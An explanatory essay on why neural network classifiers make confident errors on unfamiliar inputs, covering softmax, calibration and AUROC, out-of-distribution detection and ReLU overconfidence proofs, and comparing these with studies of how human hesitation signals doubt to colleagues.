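# Confident machine errors on unfamiliar inputs, and whether a warning signal can be restored

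## Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network learns a task from examples, but is then used on inputs that differ from them, such as photographs from a new hospital, a foggy road, or a question on a subject that its training data barely covered. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Some errors under shift are inevitable, but people don't always get a warning before an error does harm. A person who is unsure tends to slow down or ask, which lets a colleague step in. A network can make a "confident error", which is a wrong answer given with high confidence and no sign of uncertainty.

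A human example comes from *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* (Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich, 2021), which followed ten pairs of supervising physicians and residents (doctors in specialist training) in British Columbia. One resident on a hospital ward could not tell what disease a set of laboratory results pointed to, but saw that they were abnormal and needed attention, and asked the supervisor for help. The supervisor's opinion of the resident rose slightly.

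In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that sorts photographs of rashes into hives, shingles and cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection). They developed it on images from two South Korean emergency departments and tested it on 100 images from a third. It labelled 96 correctly, but it gave two of its four wrong labels probabilities of 97% and 100%, and presented both in the same way as its correct ones.

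This contrast makes people look slightly better than they are. Another resident in the ward study delayed important care while working alone overnight, and the supervisor found out only afterwards. Still, human doubt often shows in ways that others can use, even if the only sign is that the person takes longer. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers who marked more of their ratings as unconfident also read more slowly and less accurately, though differences in experience may explain the link.

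### What a warning signal needs

A warning signal is anything observable before harm is done that indicates an operator, human or machine, may be wrong. It works only if the operator's state differs when it is likely to be wrong, the difference shows outwardly, someone notices it, and there is still time to act. The *early warning system* entry from UNDRR, the United Nations disaster-risk office, similarly lists four elements, ranging from knowledge of the risk to readiness to respond, and a failure in any one of them can cause the whole system to fail.

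An autopilot can compensate for a growing fault without alerting the crew. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had too little time to work out the cause. The aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, a fuel leak unbalanced the wings, and the autopilot corrected by gradually turning the control wheel. All three crew members could have seen the wheel move, but neither pilot noticed until the second officer remarked on an odd fuel reading.

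Norman then imagines the captain handing control to a first officer instead. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason. This is an early version of the comparison between people and classifiers. Norman also gives a counterexample, which shows that a signal from a person or a machine is informative only if it changes when something is wrong. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The captain did not reply to the first officer's callouts, but this captain hardly ever replied, so the first officer could not tell from the silence that anything was wrong.

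The rash classifier's failure was different, because the medical staff reading the images never saw its probabilities. Two of its four errors had probabilities of 69% and 73%, low enough to justify a second look, but Lee and colleagues showed the staff in their experiment only the label.

Hesitation here means behaviour that someone else can observe, such as a delay, a question, a low confidence score on a screen or a refusal to answer. This definition requires no claim about machine feelings. For example, a thermostat hesitates in this sense if it flashes a light whenever its sensor readings conflict.

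### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class it can name. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose the rash classifier gives logits of 5 for shingles, 1 for hives and 0.5 for cellulitis. The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1.6, and the probability of shingles is 148.4 divided by 152.8, or 97%. Engineers call the largest probability the maximum softmax probability and usually treat it as the classifier's confidence.

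The formula divides all the confidence among the three diseases, even for an unfamiliar input, because it has no option for "none of these". It uses only the differences between logits, so an image that scores poorly for every disease can receive the same confidence as one that scores well for shingles. Subtracting 10 from all three scores, for example, gives −5, −9 and −9.5 but leaves shingles at 97%. Larger differences produce higher confidence. Doubling the original logits to 10, 2 and 1 raises the confidence to 99.95% without changing the order of the classes.

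Confidence also compresses a lot of information into a single number. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) considers a standard image network that represents each picture by 768 numbers before computing its logits. Around any given picture, there is one direction in that 768-dimensional space along which the maximum probability changes fastest. Small movements in the 767 perpendicular directions leave it almost unchanged, so a picture can be unusual in many ways that barely affect the confidence. This matters because deployed vision systems commonly accept predictions above a confidence threshold and abstain below it, either declining to answer or handing the case to someone else, so a confident error goes through unchecked.

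Processing time is not a warning sign either, at least in an ordinary network. The image passes through a fixed sequence of layers, and the number of multiplications depends on the size of the network and the image, not on what the image shows, so a baffling rash takes as long to process as a textbook one. Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time*, contrast this fixed amount of computation with human reaction time, which varies from case to case.

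Engineers can design networks that spend more effort on some inputs than on others. Kumbhar and colleagues used a network with early exits, points at which it can stop and answer before the last layer. Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, built a model that gathers random pulses of evidence about a handwritten digit and answers once its uncertainty falls below a set level. It answered quickly when shown a clear 0 and took substantially longer when a digit looked like both a 4 and a 7, much as a person would. But the delay in such a model comes from its own probabilities, so if an unfamiliar image pushed them rapidly towards a wrong digit, the model would give that wrong answer quickly.

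### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 60 are right, it is overconfident on that group by 30 percentage points.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, extends the sum to predictions at many levels of confidence. In the usual procedure, which Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, set out, the evaluator sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions $n_m$ it holds out of the total $N$:

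$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\right|$$

If the 100 overconfident predictions are the whole test, the ECE is 0.30. Adding 300 predictions made at 70% confidence, of which 210 are right, lowers it to 0.075, because three quarters of the predictions are now in a bin where confidence matches accuracy.

That averaging is a serious weakness when the errors of interest are rare. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident and 90% accurate on 9,900 familiar inputs, but 90% confident and 60% accurate on 100 unfamiliar ones. Overall it is right 8,970 times in 10,000, and its ECE is 0.003. Almost anyone would call that excellent, but it hides the 30-point gap on the unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues measured an ECE of only 0.02 for the rash classifier, which made errors at 97% and 100% probability. The average was low because 84 of the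 classifier's 100 predictions carried a probability of 100%, and all but one of those were right.

ECE also ignores direction, so an underconfident model scores as badly as an equally overconfident one. For example, Hekler and colleagues found an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, a recent image network whose confidence was generally lower than its accuracy on familiar images. The result also depends on how many bins the evaluator chooses, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out.

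A deeper limitation is that calibration describes groups of answers, so it can be perfect even when confidence doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a deliberately absurd example, in which a classifier's confidence on every input is replaced with its overall accuracy. A classifier that is right on 80 of 100 inputs would then have 80% confidence in every answer. Its ECE would be exactly zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding the 20 errors because right and wrong answers would have the same score.

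AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting half. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5, which is what the absurd classifier gets.

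Suppose a different classifier, also right 80 times in 100, gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold at 97% would catch every error. But its calibration is terrible, with an ECE of 0.198 if the two groups fall in separate bins, because it is 95% confident in answers that are never right. Real systems can show a milder form of this combination. The ten-class image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) was overconfident on a set of 1,000 images, with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.923.

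Which property matters more is somewhat disputed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that AUROC is the less useful of the two for deployment because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores and would stay the same if a model inflated all of them equally. An example in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) supports this concern. Two models are each right 65% of the time, but one always reports 65% confidence and the other always reports 99%. They have the same AUROC, but a rule that sends any answer with confidence below 90% to a person would refer every answer from the first model and none from the second.

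That is a good reason to want calibration, but calibration isn't enough. Both models in the example have an AUROC of 0.5, and the modest one is safer only because it refers everything. A warning signal first needs good ranking, because no threshold can pick out the wrong answers unless confidence tends to be lower on them. Calibration then determines whether a threshold chosen in advance works as its designers intended, and whether a person who reads "90%" on a screen should believe it.

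### Inputs with a right answer and inputs without one

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. OOD covers two situations that call for different behaviour. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate them by what happens to the label.

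In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, a blurred photograph of shingles is still a photograph of shingles. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), who give this definition in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, include among their examples a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A new hospital's scanner can have the same effect. The model may still perform well on the shifted inputs, and ideally its confidence falls exactly as far as its accuracy does. Good results on the original data are a poor guide to how well it will perform. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), two networks for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays swapped places in the ranking when tested on another dataset.

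In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the model has no label for. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. Both available labels are wrong, but softmax still divides 100% of the probability between them. The rash classifier would have the same problem with any fourth disease, such as scabies. Lee and colleagues selected their test images by confirmed diagnosis, so every patient had one of the three conditions, and the 96% accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier handles other diseases.

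Recalibration can't fix this case within softmax. Accuracy on such inputs is zero, so a calibrated confidence would also be zero, but the largest of three probabilities that add up to one can't be less than a third. Researchers also can't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones when none are right, so they instead measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This task is called OOD detection, and its results are also reported as an AUROC. The two AUROCs are easy to confuse and can differ widely. Shin and Kim note that scores designed to flag unfamiliar inputs do worse than plain softmax confidence at finding a classifier's mistakes.

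An input can be unfamiliar to a network even when it falls within the conditions the designers planned for. Hodge and colleagues consider a car built for European roads. Chinese traffic signs fall outside its planned conditions, and safety engineers can handle them by excluding Chinese roads from those the car may use. A rare European sign falls within the planned conditions, but the network may never have learned it if only a handful of training images show it. The engineers can't exclude that sign, and may not know that the network hasn't learned it.

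Models can be confident even when the input looks normal but is irrelevant to the question. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, where a confidence of 0.5 would mean complete doubt. Average confidence was still around 0.79 when a plain black image replaced the patient's scan, and 0.90 when the replacement was a random scan from the same collection. A check for strange-looking images might catch the black image, but would probably miss the random scan because it is a normal image that belongs with a different question.

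## Experiments on human hesitation as a cue

The comparison between people and networks depends on human doubt being visible to others. Laboratory experiments support this assumption, but the signal is weaker than everyday experience suggests, and people make some dangerous errors without showing doubt.

### Why doubt takes time

Psychologists often explain the delay by evidence accumulation. Suppose someone has to say which of two boxes on a screen holds more dots. Each moment of looking gives a noisy impression, and the person keeps a running total, adding impressions that favour the left box and subtracting those that favour the right. They answer "left" when the total reaches an upper threshold and "right" when it reaches a lower one. This is the drift diffusion model, which Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, extend from choices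 to confidence. Over a short time $dt$, the total $x$ changes by

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

where $v$ is the average strength of the evidence and $s\,dW$ is random noise of size $s$. If the total starts at zero and the thresholds lie at $+a$ and $-a$, two standard formulas give the chance of a right answer and the average time to reach one:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right)$$

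Suppose $a$ and $s$ are both 1 and time is in seconds. With strong evidence ($v = 2$), the person is right 98% of the time and takes 0.48 seconds on average. With weak evidence ($v = 0.5$), they are right 73% of the time and take 0.92 seconds. As $v$ approaches zero, accuracy approaches 50% and the average time approaches one second. In this model, people are slowest when they have no evidence, whereas an ordinary network takes no longer than usual in that case.

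That explains why hard questions take longer, but not why, among equally hard questions, people feel less sure of the ones they answered slowly. In the simplest version of the model, every decision ends at the same threshold of evidence, so confidence should be the same every time. Calder-Travis and colleagues favour the explanation that people treat the time itself as information. Someone who takes two seconds to gather 10 units of evidence is more likely to be facing a hard question, and so to be wrong, than someone who gathers them in one second. Confidence then reflects the evidence minus a penalty for time, although people don't adjust the penalty perfectly to the task.

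Slower responses can also come with higher confidence. People who are trying to be accurate rather than quick wait for more evidence, which makes them slower but more accurate and more confident. An observer who doesn't know how careful they are being could easily mistake their slowness for doubt.

The model also allows for fast errors. If the running total starts close to the wrong threshold, for example because the person already expects that answer, a little noise can carry it across almost at once. If people take speed as a sign that a question was easy, such an error should feel like a confident answer.

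Measured correlations between response time and confidence vary a lot. *Left or right?*, which tested judgments of width and choices between openings, found a correlation of −0.12 in one experiment and −0.33 in another, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Some pauses have little to do with doubt. In *Confidence response times*, Chen and Rahnev (2023) examined how long people take to rate their confidence after answering, and found that people are quickest to give the rating they use most often, whether it is high or low.

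### Reading another person's doubt

A delay warns others only if they can interpret it. *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions* (Patel, Fleming and Kilner, 2012) tested whether people can see doubt in the movement of a hand. Two volunteers decided which of two briefly shown images contained a patch with higher contrast, moved a marble into one of two holes to answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A program adjusted the difficulty to keep them right about 71% of the time. Thirteen observers, who had all done the task, then watched 390 clips of the volunteers' hands and guessed the confidence ratings. Every clip started 300 milliseconds before the hand moved, so observers could use only the movement and not the delay before it.

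The observers could still judge the volunteers' confidence from their movements. Twelve of the 13 observers gave reliably lower confidence ratings to slower movements, and the observers' guesses rose very consistently with the volunteers' own ratings (t = 9.2 across observers). The observers had more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, doing better than chance but clearly worse than the volunteers did with their own ratings. Averaging all 13 observers' guesses, after correcting for each observer's tendency to rate high or low, worked better than relying on any single observer.

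The observers also seemed to judge the volunteers' confidence against their own speed. Those who moved more slowly than the volunteers tended to rate the volunteers as more confident than themselves, and those who moved faster tended to rate them as less confident. This pattern held for 11 of the 13 observers. A fast colleague may therefore see doubt in a hesitation that a slower one would take for normal working speed.

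Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, tested 48 women in pairs. One woman in each pair heard two tones, chose the higher one and privately rated her confidence from 1 to 4. The other sat beside her and guessed the rating. In one condition the observer heard the tones too, and in another she wore a soundproof headset and could judge only from her partner's behaviour.

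Observers picked up a little of their partner's confidence in both conditions. When the partner's rating rose by one point, the observer's guess rose by about 0.2 points if the observer could hear the tones and 0.17 if not. Response time accounted for 42% of the link between rating and guess with the tones, and 49% without.

The study also measured how well these guesses separated the partner's right answers from her wrong ones, on the same scale as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

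| Whose rating | What the person had to go on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's own | The tones and her own decision | 0.60 |
| An observer's | The tones and her partner's behaviour | 0.59 |
| An observer's | Her partner's behaviour only | 0.53 |
| The listener's own, later | A silent video of herself | 0.53 |

Vuillaume and colleagues conclude that people read others' confidence as accurately as they judge their own, but this held only for observers who heard the tones, and they may mostly have been judging how hard the question was. Observers who had only the behaviour to go on did barely better than chance, and did no better when watching themselves on screen. Even a listener's own confidence, at 0.60, was a poor guide to her errors. However, the tones differed by only a few hertz, so these scores may understate how well doubt shows in easier tasks.

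### Doubt on the road and in the operating room

In *How Sure is the Driver?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) looked for the same relation in a driving simulator. Seventeen drivers each faced 80 left turns at junctions where a truck blocked their view of an oncoming car until the truck pulled away. They pressed a button for "go" or "wait" as soon as they had decided, made the turn, and then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they had been when they pressed it.

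Slower decisions went with lower confidence (correlation −0.27). The ratings also made sense given the traffic, because a larger gap made drivers more confident about going and less confident about waiting. Other road users can't see a button press, but they might see the car start to move. However, the time when drivers first pressed the throttle correlated only weakly (0.28) with the button time, and drivers often began to press the throttle before the oncoming car came into view.

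During the turn itself, a given driver's confidence was linked to the car's path but not to its speed. On confident turns the car passed closer to the centre of the junction, and on less confident ones it strayed further from that driver's usual line. The result about distance from the centre is hard to interpret, because the paper's methods section describes corner-cutting as passing far from the centre and its results section describes it as passing close. No observers judged how confident the drivers were, so the study doesn't show whether a person would notice these differences. The drivers also rated their confidence after the turn, when they already knew how it had gone.

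Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) studied how surgeons slow down during real work in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*. They interviewed 28 surgeons and watched five of them through 29 operations, for a total of 147 hours. By "slowing down" they mean a shift from routine to effortful attention, which needn't involve a slower pace. The mildest form is "fine-tuning", in which the surgeon deals with a minor event while continuing the procedure. Surgeons also withdrew from conversation to concentrate, removed distractions such as music, or, in the extreme case, stopped operating.

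HealthLeaders Media's *4 Signs of Surgeons' Inattention in the OR* (2010) reprints several of the observed cases, though its headline wrongly presents these responses as lapses. In one, a surgeon noticed bleeding just after a fellow (a surgeon in advanced training) had divided the patient's bile duct, and stopped talking to look. The fellow went on talking, and the resident and medical student kept nodding along to the music. The researcher could see the surgeon's concern, but the team apparently missed it. In another case, the surgeon noticed unusual anatomy, suggested stopping, and put a hand in the way to keep the fellow from continuing. Doubt did interrupt the procedure in this case, but only because the surgeon who had the doubt acted on it.

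These surgeons may show doubt more usefully than most. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the researchers chose people with a reputation for excellent surgical judgment. *'Slowing Down When You Should'* (2010), a companion paper by the same group, presents as a hypothesis the idea that slowing down is important for expert judgment.

### Errors without hesitation

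Moulton and colleagues also saw what they call "drifting", in which surgeons fail to slow down when they should. One surgeon had carefully exposed an artery that ran in an unusual place. Half an hour later, while chatting, the surgeon and a trainee forgot about the artery and tied it off together with the bile duct. Another surgeon said that bile duct injuries always happen in easy gallbladder operations. Often the first evidence of drifting is the error itself, so nobody has a chance to step in.

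Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, gave 117 medical residents eight written cases each to diagnose. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and wrong ones 129, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. If the times follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. The figure compares residents' averages, so a colleague timing a single diagnosis would probably be worse at telling whether it was wrong.

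The experiment tried to make residents wrongly repeat an earlier diagnosis. They first reviewed a case with a given diagnosis, and later saw a patient with similar symptoms but a different disease. Overall the priming failed, as residents gave the earlier diagnosis about as often without it. In the four cases where it seemed to have some effect, residents who repeated the earlier diagnosis took 115 seconds, the same as those who were right, while those who made other errors took 136. This finding is tentative, because only 28 residents made the primed error. A warning would be especially useful when a case looks familiar but has a different answer, and response time gave none here. The residents' stated confidence may have given a weak one, at 54% for these errors against 63% for correct diagnoses.

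On puzzles designed to invite a wrong first guess, *A Cue for Rational Reasoning* similarly found no difference in response time between correct answers and the tempting wrong ones. It also reports that response time and confidence rose together, with a correlation of 0.53 on one version of the test, whereas confidence usually falls as response time rises.

When clinicians' behaviour reveals little, asking them whether they are unsure or want help is of limited use. Staal and colleagues cite earlier work by Meyer and colleagues, in which neither clinicians' confidence nor their intention to seek help correctly reflected their accuracy. In Staal and colleagues' own study, residents wanted extra resources for 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

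In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns' average accuracy fell from 0.65 on easy cases to 0.40 on difficult ones, a drop of more than a third, but their confidence ratings fell by only about 15%. Differences in confidence between interns explained 18% of the differences in their accuracy on easy cases but only 2% on difficult ones, and giving the interns feedback on their performance didn't help.

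Results for other clinicians are more mixed. Physiotherapists in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on an easy case of back pain, where 94% of them chose the same diagnosis. On a harder case, only 44% chose the most popular diagnosis, and average confidence fell appropriately to 62. But it fell no further on the case they rated most difficult, where it was 63. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of facial skin lesions, accuracy didn't seem to follow confidence, but it did roughly follow how difficult participants thought each lesion was. Asking people how hard a case is may sometimes give a better warning of errors than asking how sure they are.

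Drivers can also make an error without facing a decision. In what road-safety researchers call a "look but failed to see" crash, a driver looks towards an approaching vehicle, doesn't register it and pulls out. There is no reason to expect hesitation, because as far as the driver knows the road is clear. Bontje and Zgonnikov mention inattention as one possible cause of left-turn crashes, along with misjudging when the other car will arrive. Their simulator could help explain only the misjudgments, since every left turn had an oncoming car and drivers soon had reason to expect one.

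### From hesitation to intervention

None of these studies measured whether one person's visible hesitation led another to step in and prevent an error. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024), which studied groups of two to four people around a touchscreen. Members saw the same faint patterns and privately chose one of four answers. They then had to agree, without talking, by dragging markers to the same place on the screen. Cardboard barriers hid everything except their arms.

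Groups were less likely to adopt the answer of someone who started moving late, and more likely to adopt the answer of someone who moved fast at the start. They were right about 11 percentage points more often than their average member, but about 5 points less often than their best member. The weaker influence of late starters fits the idea that people discount a hesitant colleague. It also fits a simpler explanation, that unsure people give way more readily regardless of how others interpret their movements. Fast movers had more influence even when they were wrong, so a group that follows its quickest member will sometimes adopt a confident error.

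In hospitals and clinics, people often tell others when they are unsure. Trainee doctors in *Self-entrustment* consulted their supervisors when they were "in doubt", especially if the problem seemed risky. One called because the patient's history left it unclear whether to prescribe an inhaler or prednisone. The ward study by Gilchrist and colleagues lists eight ways supervisors adjusted their help, from answering questions to correcting a resident's orders or treating the patient themselves. The study doesn't count how many of these interventions began with a visible pause and how many with a request, or compare the outcomes with what would have happened without them.

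A direct test of whether observers rely on timing looks feasible. Vuillaume and colleagues suggest having actors perform the task and answer at random speeds, or at speeds that don't match their apparent confidence. If the observers could also take over from the actors, experimenters could count how many errors the observers prevented and how many correct decisions they interrupted.

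## Proofs about confidence far from the training data

A trained network is a mathematical function, so researchers can sometimes prove how confident it will be on inputs that nobody has tried. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer on inputs far enough from its training data. However, "far" has a special meaning in the theorem, and networks often become less confident on the unfamiliar images that researchers actually test.

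### Why confidence tends to 1

ReLU networks apply the rectified linear unit between their layers, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a given input, each unit is therefore either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

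Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves away from zero in a straight line. The regions have flat sides and no dents, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the region's weights and constant for that class. The logit with the steepest slope outgrows the rest, so its probability tends to 1:

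$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,+\, a_j - a_k}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

Suppose a network takes a single input $x$ and chooses between two classes, A and B. From training points between −1 and 1, it learns to give A the logit $x$ and B the logit $-x$. Its confidence in A is then $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which is 88% at $x = 1$, the edge of the training data, and 99.995% at $x = 5$. There were no training examples that far out, and the right answer there could be B or neither class.

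Shrinking the logits only moves the overconfidence farther from the training data. Dividing both logits by 10 lowers the confidence at $x = 5$ to 73%, but it returns to 99.995% by $x = 50$.

### Conditions and limits

The theorem covers networks with ReLU or similar piecewise linear units and a linear output layer, including the convolutional and residual networks common in image recognition. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It holds for almost any direction, but not all, because in a few directions two classes tie for the steepest slope. It doesn't specify how far an input must be from the training data before confidence becomes high, and confidence may fall for a while before it rises.

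The proof does not involve training. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that the scope of such results is often overstated. It distinguishes what an architecture can represent from what training converges to, and stresses that the theorem is about ReLU.

The argument fails for networks that use layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard spread for each input, so the layers after it never receive very large values. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that this keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation keeps them bounded only on the training set. Even bounded logits can produce extreme confidence. In the two-class example, a gap of 10 between the logits is enough for 99.995%.

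A bounded output can still be wrong. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation bounds the average output of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. They also trained small real networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on larger proteins than any in the training data. The predictions explained 50% of the variation with layer normalisation and 31% without it, compared with about 60% on proteins of familiar sizes.

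For images, the main limit is that pixel values must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They still tried the construction, multiplying images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images. Classifiers can therefore be very confident about valid images of noise, but the researchers deliberately pushed these images towards high confidence, so the results are a poor guide to how often such errors occur in use.

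Some inputs, such as dates, have no upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) considers a network that predicts the severity of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. The paper extends the theorem to cases where only some of the inputs grow, since the fixed ones can be treated as part of the constant. In its example, doctors recorded a patient's history between 2005 and 2008, and the network must interpret a scan from 2025. The scan looks like any other, but the 17-year gap may be enough to push nearly all the probability onto one stage of the disease. This can happen only if the date affects the classes differently, so a network that had learned to ignore the date would be no more confident in 2025 than in 2008.

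### Networks that lose confidence with distance

Rising confidence isn't inevitable in a classifier. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares each input with stored training examples $x_l$, and its logits are

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

where $\alpha_{kl}$ is the weight that example $l$ carries for class $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from every example all the terms vanish, so the logits all approach zero and softmax gives each class the same probability.

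An RBF version of the two-class problem could store one example of A at 1 and one of B at −1. With $\gamma = 1$ and weights of 1 and −1, its confidence is 88% at $x = 1$, the same as the ReLU network's, and 50% at $x = 5$. Hein and colleagues also proved how far an input must be from the stored points for an RBF network's confidence to be near chance. In this example, confidence is within one percentage point of 50% for any input more than about 2.3 units from both points.

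### Evidence that confidence often falls

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that the confidence of ReLU networks separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the dataset and network. If the networks always grew more confident on unfamiliar inputs, their confidence would be useless for detecting them.

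Their explanation is that a deep network acts as a filter. Training teaches it to pick out the features that distinguish its classes and discard everything else. An unrelated image rarely contains those features in the usual combinations, so the last hidden layer responds weakly or in an odd pattern. If $\lVert z \rVert$ is the strength of that response and $c$ measures how well its pattern matches the nearest class (1 is a perfect match), then with $K$ classes

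$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\lVert z \rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+c\right)}}$$

Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three of the ten handwritten digits. One digit image had a strength of 9.8 and a match of 0.64, so the formula gives a confidence of over 99.99%. A picture of clothing had a strength of 1.3 and a match of 0.23, so the formula gives 56%, and the network's actual confidence was 61%.

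However, the filter misses some unfamiliar images. Another picture of clothing got 99.4% confidence, and a network trained on clothing gave more than 99% confidence to two of the paper's four example digits.

Pearce and colleagues also estimated why confidence fails as a detector. They trained a standard image network on each of five datasets and tested how well it detected images from the other four, using a score based on how evenly the softmax probabilities were spread. The average AUROC was 0.884, which is 0.116 below a perfect score. They attributed 0.042 of that gap to unfamiliar images landing in high-confidence regions beyond the training data, together with ambiguity among the training images, and the other 0.074 to "feature overlap", in which familiar and unfamiliar images produce the same response in the last hidden layer. The split depends on how accurately they modelled those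 responses. If the split is roughly right, feature overlap, which no adjustment to softmax could have fixed, accounted for more of the gap than the mechanism in the theorem.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* that outputs on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this output gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get 10%.

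Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text. For each test set, they trained a separate model to tell its contents from the training data. The easier that was, the closer the original network's outputs tended to be to the constant. The test on Amazon reviews by unfamiliar users is weaker evidence than it seems, because they kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident in their errors anyway.

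The proposed mechanism resembles Pearce and colleagues' filter. Each layer responds mainly to the few patterns training inputs produce, so the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the network. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the fixed numbers each layer adds regardless of the input. In trained networks, the biases produce an output close to the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues proved part of this for simplified ReLU networks with inputs of limited size. Their theorem shows that the output collapses if the signal misses a very narrow set of patterns at any layer, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular unfamiliar input will miss them.

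The drift also has exceptions. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted toward the constant when the researchers blurred the images, but away from it when they added speckled noise. Its age estimates rose as the noise increased, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

Even when a network's output drifts toward the optimal constant solution, its confidence may stay high. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, that solution is 95% confidence in "healthy", and a network that reverted to it on an unreadable scan would make a confident error.

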